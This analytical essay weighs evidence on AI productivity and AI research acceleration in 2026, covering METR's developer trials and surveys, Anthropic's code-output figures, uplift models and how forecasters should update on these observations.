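METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

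Suppose a task took one of them 119 minutes with AI. It would have taken about 100 minutes by hand, but she would have guessed about 149.

The slowdown is hard to dismiss because the same people did tasks with and without AI, and didn't choose which tasks to use it for. But the trial only covered people who already knew their code well. Someone who has worked on a program for years needs little help finding the right part of the code, and an AI tool starts with none of that experience. The trial doesn't show that AI slows down beginners, or experienced people working on unfamiliar code.

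*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares the trial with two more favourable results. In one experiment, developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI. In the other, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26% among 4,867 developers at three large companies, and less experienced developers gained most. Both experiments tested tools that predate agents, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

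METR's trial is now a poor guide to how much agents speed people up, because the best models at the time had a time horizon of under two hours, compared with about a work week today. But the developers in the trial overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because most of the evidence about newer agents comes from asking people how much faster they work.

### Why the repeat trial failed

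METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, with data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

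Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the trial didn't establish that AI saved any time. METR thinks AI probably did save time, and that the trial missed much of the benefit because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to join METR's trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

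Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9.6 hours each and the other two to 2 hours each. The whole list then takes 80.8 hours instead of 100, a saving of 19%. If she keeps the last two tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial will record a saving of only 4%.

If 40% of the participants were like her, and the rest submitted every task and saved 4%, the true average saving would be about 10%. If a third of the developers METR approached had also refused to join, and AI halved the time those developers' work took, the average for everyone approached would be 23%, almost six times the measured 4%.

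But a 23% time saving makes developers only 1.3 times as fast. Selection could easily have hidden a useful gain in this trial, but to hide an average tenfold speed-up, it would have had to remove most of the developers and tasks that benefited. METR thinks it affected only a minority of each.

METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the measured average time without AI would have been too short.

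Agents also made it harder to record how long developers spend on a task. A developer might give an agent a bug to fix and work on something else for an hour while it runs. Counting the whole hour as time spent on the bug makes AI look slow, but counting only the minutes the developer spent on the bug leaves out the time lost switching between tasks.

These problems mostly make AI look less useful than it was, but one could make it look more useful. Some developers said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. If they accepted worse code from an agent, fixing it later would take back some of the time they saved.

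METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, runs to mid-November 2026 and includes no newer trial comparing work with and without AI. The fixed-task pilot described earlier, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, avoids the problem of withheld tasks because everyone gets the same job, but that job may not resemble their usual work. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop people from withholding tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would sign up if they might have to work without AI for the whole trial.

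### What developers estimate for themselves

Surveys cost less than trials and can include people who refuse to work without AI. For a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from a 1.4-fold to a twofold increase.

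The speed-up from AI can be much larger than the gain in value when people take on new tasks because AI has made them easy. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours of her week on her usual work and one hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 59 hours, so she seems about 1.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen by 2.5%.

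Workers surveyed for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company's spending on AI, described a similar change in what they worked on. They reported using agents largely for unfamiliar code, exploration and tasks they would otherwise have put off. The survey asked each person only about their own time, so its estimates leave out the hours people spent dealing with AI-generated material from colleagues.

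METR's respondents also estimated how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median estimates were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The increase is plausible, since agents improved a lot that year, but the 2025 figure is doubtful because METR's first trial, which ran at about that time, found a slowdown. The developers in that trial may have been unusual, but they too believed that AI was helping them.

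The developers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, as in the example of the 119-minute task. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 2 times for March 2026 should have been about 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, so the lower figure is a reason to treat the survey with caution rather than a reliable correction.

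METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could view public output from two, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Two others made claims about agents that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the quantity had risen more than the value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

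Seven people are far too few to show how common exaggeration is, and some valuable work is private. But Ruthenis wanted this kind of check when he asked for named projects, and the public work supported neither of the two claims that METR could compare with it.

The sample wasn't representative either. METR found many of the respondents through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected.

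### Anthropic's figures on its own code

Forecasters with short timelines care most about gains at AI companies themselves, and Anthropic has published more figures about these than most.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high.

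The company warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the new Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The poll covered projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded projects like the researcher's dashboard. But respondents still had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which the developers in METR's first trial had done badly.

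METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had used the survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, so a poor survey can understate AI capability as well as overstate it.

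Anthropic also describes particular jobs, including one in April 2026 in which Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. As with Searls's three-hour project, nobody would otherwise have done the work, so it didn't save four years of labour. The result is still impressive and probably useful.

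### From more code to more research

Coding is only part of an engineer's job, so an engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't do eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the increase in code to estimate researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything without AI to produce the same benefit.

The simplest version uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

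research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives an uplift of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Kwa found that the uplift barely changes if code and other work are closer complements, although that would seem to make it much smaller.

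The reason is that researchers can move their time. If code is of little use without more experiments and analysis, they should spend less time coding and more on those. For code output to rise eightfold anyway, AI must have made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers should spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. With g for the speed-up in coding and σ for the elasticity,

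uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

increase in code = g^σ / uplift^(σ−1)

Setting the increase to 8 and β to 0.5 gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The close agreement is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of changing σ is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code increased. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to the actual increase of 8. A much larger or smaller increase would have made the answer depend more on σ.

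Kwa also argues that σ is probably at least 0.5, because lower values require implausibly fast coding by people who spend hardly any time on it. Demirer and colleagues' model of GitHub used 0.25, which in Kwa's formulas would require a coding speed-up of about 270 times. The two elasticities don't measure exactly the same thing, but the comparison adds to doubts that the 9% ceiling on releases applies to a company that can reorganise its work.

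Kwa's result depends more on what the eightfold figure means. Some of the increase may be padding. In METR's first trial, the ten developers with suitable data wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Kwa thinks padding can't explain most of Anthropic's increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. That figure then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

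Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to between 1.8 and 2.1 times if the code is also 1.8 times as long as it needs to be.

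The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. But they may write extra code because working with agents is fun. If so, the amount of code is weaker evidence of how useful it is, and the argument for a σ of at least 0.5 is weaker too.

Nate Rush, also at METR, thought Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from one measure. Rush suggested the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. This would leave around 2.7 times as much useful code, and an uplift of about 1.6 by the simplest formula.

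The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI matters as much as any of these objections, and Kwa is very unsure of it. If it was a third, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2, or only 1.4 with Rush's discounts. But Kwa's calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa's own central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 times, but a range of roughly 1.4 to 3.2 times for mid-2026 is easier to defend, because nobody outside Anthropic has the data to settle the disputed assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, which is within that range. Even the low end is a substantial gain, but it is far below what "eight times as much code"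 seems to imply.

AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that multiplying researchers' speed by U multiplies overall research speed by about U^0.55. By this rule, researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make AI research 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double its speed.

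### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later examined Anthropic more directly, spending 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and that METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

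METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR didn't ask to test those models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times.

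Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

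The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see one large jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. With the newer, unreleased internal models included, a lasting acceleration fits the scores better than a single jump. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

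It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, but it was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

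In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that this estimate fits quite well with a doubling of progress, even though the two sound incompatible. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

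Cotra reasons that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up, and AI's share of it, are uncertain. Finding better methods also takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that today's uplift may be about tenfold.

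This calculation greatly magnifies any error in the starting figure. If progress at Anthropic had sped up by only 1.4 times, methods would have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and squaring those gives an uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2, before any allowance for harder problems. That range is close to Kwa's estimate for earlier in the year. The agreement between Cotra's figure and the Slack polls therefore doesn't strongly confirm either.

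Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers move faster.

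METR could still state its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. But outsiders can't examine its reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI, and those reasons matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

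The redactions make the estimate less certain, but they give little reason to assume it is too high. Anthropic's public statement had erred on the low side. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which read the private version of the same report, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

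Outsiders will be able to check part of the result as Anthropic releases the models for which METR saw only scores, or better ones. If the acceleration is real and lasting, the released models' public results should keep rising at about the new rate. Outsiders still won't be able to tell from those results how much of the gain came from AI, and they will learn little about work without clear right answers, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

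## Which observations should change a forecast

METR's report on Anthropic changed some forecasts within a week. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly forecasts when AI systems will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers. In August 2026 its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that it would probably happen in 2027 and named METR's report as the biggest reason.

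How much an observation should change a forecast depends on what each view led people to expect. This is why one heavily redacted report about one company can count for a lot while more than a year of weak demand for new apps seems to count for little, though a critic could fairly question the difference.

### Personal assistants that didn't arrive

Cotra and Kokotajlo discussed a similar problem on LessWrong around January 2025. Cotra had expected that by then an AI assistant would book flights, reserve restaurant tables and shop for simple goods well enough to be worth using. She had thought it would arrive when agents could do half-hour coding tasks. Agents could already do coding tasks that took people several hours, but she still had no such assistant.

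Cotra argued that forecasters would have shortened their timelines a little if assistants had appeared in 2024, so they should lengthen them a little because none did. This is right because a forecaster's confidence today should equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a claim, thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing an assistant this year, and would become 80% confident if they saw one. If x is their confidence after not seeing one, then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × x = 50%, so x is 42.5%.

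How much confidence to lose depends on the forecaster's model of progress. Cotra framed this as whether superintelligence by 2027 would require personal assistants in 2024. She wrote that many people strongly believed it would, Kokotajlo hardly did, and she was somewhere in between. Kokotajlo called this reasonable. He pointed out that in a scenario he wrote in 2021, the age of the AI assistant began only in 2026, and said he expected widely useful assistants a year or two before superintelligence.

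The absence of such assistants in 2024 was weak evidence against Cotra's model and almost none against Kokotajlo's. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, even predicted that assistants would struggle to find many users in mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) marks this as correct. Sceptics would have predicted the same, so the result is no reason to prefer his view to theirs.

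Evidence could still refute Kokotajlo's model. If useful assistants come a year or two before superintelligence, someone who expects superintelligence by the end of 2027 should expect those assistants to be in wide use by about the end of 2026. Their absence in 2027 would be strong evidence against that forecast, although it was only weak evidence in 2024.

Cotra's timelines had become shorter overall because agents had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She wrote that her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if the assistants had arrived as well. This is a good way to treat a missing product, because she counted its absence as evidence without letting it outweigh stronger evidence about a different ability.

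### What gives an observation weight

Many disappointing results do not help us choose between the views people cite them to support. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some readers took its modest improvements as evidence that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these readers might not have understood the thesis. It concerns how slowly the economy absorbs a technology, so a new model's strength or weakness does not test it directly.

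A result deserves more weight when someone said in advance that it would change their mind, because people can usually fit a result to their view afterwards. In spring 2026 Todd suspected that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was either a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run. He listed what would change his mind, including the next one or two big releases also being above trend. METR later found that Anthropic's scores had kept rising at nearly twice the old rate. That finding is more convincing because Todd had asked for such evidence before anyone published it.

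Even a written prediction can leave graders a choice of what to measure against. When the AI Futures Project graded the time horizon prediction in *AI 2027*, it found that progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace against one trajectory and 0.66 times against another. The 0.66 figure came from the graph it had published in 2025, which contained an error. The group reported both figures, but a less careful grader could have reported either one alone without appearing dishonest.

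For a missing result to count against a forecast, the forecast must also say when the result was due. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had taken seriously the idea that 2025 would bring very fast progress, which he thought might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, so he counted the shortfall against the idea. Progress sped up in 2026, but that doesn't make his update a mistake, because the prediction was about 2025.

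An observation is weak evidence about the product claim without a record of human help. A count also needs to be hard to inflate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. But a company could make such a forecast come true by having agents write more code than anyone needs, so even if it had come true, it would have been weak evidence about useful software.

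The people and projects observed should be typical of those the claim is about. Each new observation should also be able to come out differently from the last, because ten results with the same cause provide little more evidence than one.

The table below shows how the main kinds of evidence rate on these tests. Each grade applies only to the claim in its row and to the evidence available in December 2026.

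| Observation | Claim it tests | In its favour | Main weakness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New app counts | AI makes simple apps cheap to build | Large, well-timed rise | Anyone can add to the count | Strong |
| Releases per developer | Developers get more done | Matched comparison | Effect may be close to zero; content of releases unknown | Weak |
| Use of new apps | The new software is valuable | Hard to inflate | Good apps can go unnoticed | Moderate |
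| Merged code that survives | Agents complete tasks to a usable standard | Follows code for months | Reviewers removed much of the bad work | Moderate |
| Renewed spending | Agents are valuable to customers | Customers pay for mistakes | Few agent contracts are old enough | Weak so far |
| Randomised trials | Developers get more done | Fair comparison | Best result is for early-2025 tools; later trial lost its keenest users | Strong for old tools, weak for new |
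| Self-reported speed-ups | Developers get more done | Recent | People overestimate | Weak |
| Acceleration inside AI companies | AI speeds up AI research | Covers unreleased models | One company; key evidence redacted | Moderate |
| National productivity | AI raises output across the economy | Nobody can game it | Too coarse to detect software gains | Very weak |

None of these tests the product claim well, not even app counts, since mediocre agents could have produced the apps too.

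METR's report gets a moderate grade rather than a strong one, partly because its range is so wide. Lifland and colleagues calculated from its central estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched 1.7, the median date for replacing human researchers moved to February 2027.

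But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution was 1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.24 times. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 times as an estimate for May, so if the low figure is right, AI's contribution had barely changed in six months. A result that is very unlikely under a model is a reason to question both the model and the measurement. Lifland and colleagues were right to shorten their timelines, but outsiders have less reason to be confident about the size of the change.

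### Counting the same cause three times

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that agents have made it much easier to create software people want. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) Three observations count against this claim: flat use of new iOS apps, flat use of new Android apps, and a growing share of new apps with tiny audiences.

If the claim is false, each observation has a 95% chance of appearing. If the claim is true, a lot depends on whether the stores are too crowded for good new apps to get noticed. Say there is a 40% chance that they are. Each observation is then still 95% likely in crowded stores, but only 20% likely otherwise. Its overall chance is

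0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5

and its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. Someone who treats the three as independent multiplies by 0.53 each time. But after the first observation, we should already suspect that the stores are crowded, and crowded stores would produce the other two as well.

| | Ratio if independent | Confidence | Correct ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat iOS use | 0.53 | 34% | 0.53 | 34% |
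| Flat Android use | 0.53 | 22% | 0.81 | 30% |
| More tiny audiences | 0.53 | 13% | 0.95 | 29% |

The careless calculation puts the probability of the claim at about one in eight, while the careful one puts it at better than one in four. If a fourth, unrelated observation tripled the odds in favour of the claim, the careful calculation would give 55% and the careless one only 30%, so they would disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than false.

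The AI Futures Project had this problem in its grading. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions it checked were about computing power. When it gave all 15 equal weight, it found that reality was moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, but averaging by category gave roughly 65%. The group preferred the lower figure because it didn't think computing power deserved nearly half the weight.

The August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is hard to judge. It used three methods to estimate when AI would replace a company's human programmers, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But each method only estimates how much more progress is needed. That number then goes into the same larger model, and the same people chose the model's other settings,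 so some of the agreement probably comes from what the methods share.

Enthusiasts can double-count METR's report just as easily. Mowshowitz says it moved many people towards shorter timelines. If five forecasters shorten their timelines in the same week because they all read the report, a reader may mistake their changes for five independent pieces of evidence.

### One success against many failed searches

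When the question is whether agents can do something at all, a success should change a forecast more than a failure. The earlier figures for the product claim were a 40% chance of visible output if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. With those figures, finding one product multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 8, and a failed search multiplies them by 0.63, so it would take between four and five independent failed searches to cancel the effect of one product. If a complete log of the agent's work cut the chance of a false positive from 5% to 1%, the product would multiply the odds by 40, and cancelling its effect would take between seven and eight failed searches.

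Even then, the failed searches would matter only as a reason to doubt the log. If the log is accurate and an agent did conceive, build and sell a product, that remains true however many other agents failed.

How often agents fail matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use one. A single success shows that something is possible, but most of the larger claims are about what agents can usually do. A company that publishes its best result may have tried once or 500 times. Critics' reports that they found no successes are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many people gave an agent an open-ended goal and left it alone.

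A count of attempts solves both problems. If n attempts all fail, a success rate of r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of producing that result. Setting this to 5% gives a useful upper limit:

r ≈ 3/n

If someone logged 100 serious attempts to create a product and none succeeded, the success rate for attempts of that kind would very probably be below 3%. This test would provide far better evidence than any number of App Store searches by critics, and it would cost less than many of the projects AI companies already publicise.

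### Results that need no customers

Some achievements are easy to verify without waiting for users. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have an enormous number of terms for larger grids, but there is a shortcut for calculating the determinant.

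The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so readers can verify them without trusting the companies.

Anyone can check the other result by multiplication, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. The public record for factoring such a number had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to reach 862 bits on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to reach 896 bits,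 or about 270 digits, on 19 September.

These results pass most of the tests. Nobody can inflate them, they don't depend on a crowded store, and one success is enough. They were also very surprising. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem, like one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, which he had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

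The lack of good apps is therefore not a good reason to conclude that AI can't produce new and difficult intellectual work. The results also weaken the view that agents can only copy, at least where a computer can check the answer.

The results on VP ≠ VNP and the RSA numbers provide very little evidence about agents' ability to build products. People posed VP ≠ VNP decades ago and chose the RSA numbers as public challenges, so the agents didn't have to decide what was worth doing. In the factoring work, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, directed by two people who knew what they wanted. A checker also rejects a wrong proof at once, while no tool can do the same for a bad idea for restaurant software.

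Public descriptions of advanced AI often group different abilities together. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", which includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult codebases from scratch. AI now proves unsolved theorems. That should raise our estimate of its ability to write codebases more than its ability to write novels, because software can be checked with tests, while a novel's quality depends on readers' judgment.

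### How the forecasters did

If weak real-world output from AI agents is a poor guide to AI progress, forecasters who relied on it should have done badly. The available records are only a partial test of this, because they include scores for people's predictions but seldom their reasons.

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. But company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd says it would have worked quite well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

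Only one of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger has settled came true, which seems to show the opposite. But five is a tiny sample, and the ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Todd's questions are also biased, toward outcomes that are easy to grade. Most are about benchmark scores or revenue figures, and none is about whether agents will create products that people use.

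Cotra's forecasts are useful because she published her reasoning and her mistakes. In her own review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks for 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. She predicted $17 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies, and the result was $30.5 billion. Some of the error may come from the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion for 2024. A friend's research suggested that the correct figure was $6.4 billion, which would have grown to about $24 billion at the rate she predicted.

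Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) revises a January 2026 forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. Within weeks of that forecast, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite at least once, so the post raised the guess to over 100 hours. By November, METR's figure was about a work week. The first forecast was probably too low and the second may turn out too high, although METR has since changed its tasks.

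| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025, *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025, *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| FrontierMath (a mathematics benchmark), end of 2026, Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026, superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026, *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
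| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, most forecasters | Small | Small |

The gradings of *AI 2027* are most informative when split by component, because a single grade hides most of the differences. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, but revenue was slightly ahead while coding benchmarks and the speed-up in AI research were behind. The speed-up scored badly mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. By August it put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. In November, after METR's report, it judged that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up changed more than any other component, and nobody can measure it directly.

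Forecasters with short timelines also considered real-world evidence such as revenue. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the time horizon the best single piece of evidence about automated coding, but it also cites Claude Code's revenue, which was $2.5 billion a year nine months after release. Forecasters generally gave revenue too little weight. In the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI helped to analyse, participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the actual score was 81%, yet they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

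Whether real-world software output should change a forecast depends on which output it is and what is being forecast. Marcus saw no evidence that programmers had become ten times as productive and concluded that they hadn't, and he was very probably right. By Todd's account, he also dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and was badly wrong. We don't know whether he based the second judgement on weak software output, but such output is evidence about developers' productivity and hardly bears on progress in mathematics.

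Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment were also right, including Todd, who otherwise expected rapid progress. The records suggest that a lack of products is a bad reason to predict slow progress on problems with checkable answers, but they don't justify ignoring field evidence.

### Observations that would separate the views

Cotra's January predictions include a rare test of something close to a product. She thought that by the end of 2026, AI would probably be able to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a visual novel (a simple story game) with two hours of play, about as good as the worst ones that sell on Steam. She didn't expect it to produce a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, a highly regarded game, by then. Producing the visual novel would be decent evidence that agents can make creative decisions to a low commercial standard. It wouldn't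 establish the full product claim, because someone would still have asked for a visual novel.

Longer-term tests need thresholds that people agree on before the results arrive. The thresholds below are judgements that someone with better data could improve, but reaching any of them would be clear evidence against somebody's forecast.

| By | Observation | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | A trial that assigns whole developers to AI or no AI finds a speed-up below 2× | Forecasts of rapidly growing uplift |
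| End of 2027 | In 100 logged attempts, no agent creates a product that 1,000 strangers pay for and still use after six months | The product claim for the agents tested |
| End of 2027 | Five or more of those attempts succeed | The view that agents need people to choose what to build |
| End of 2027 | No AI company can replace its human researchers with AI | The shortest timelines |
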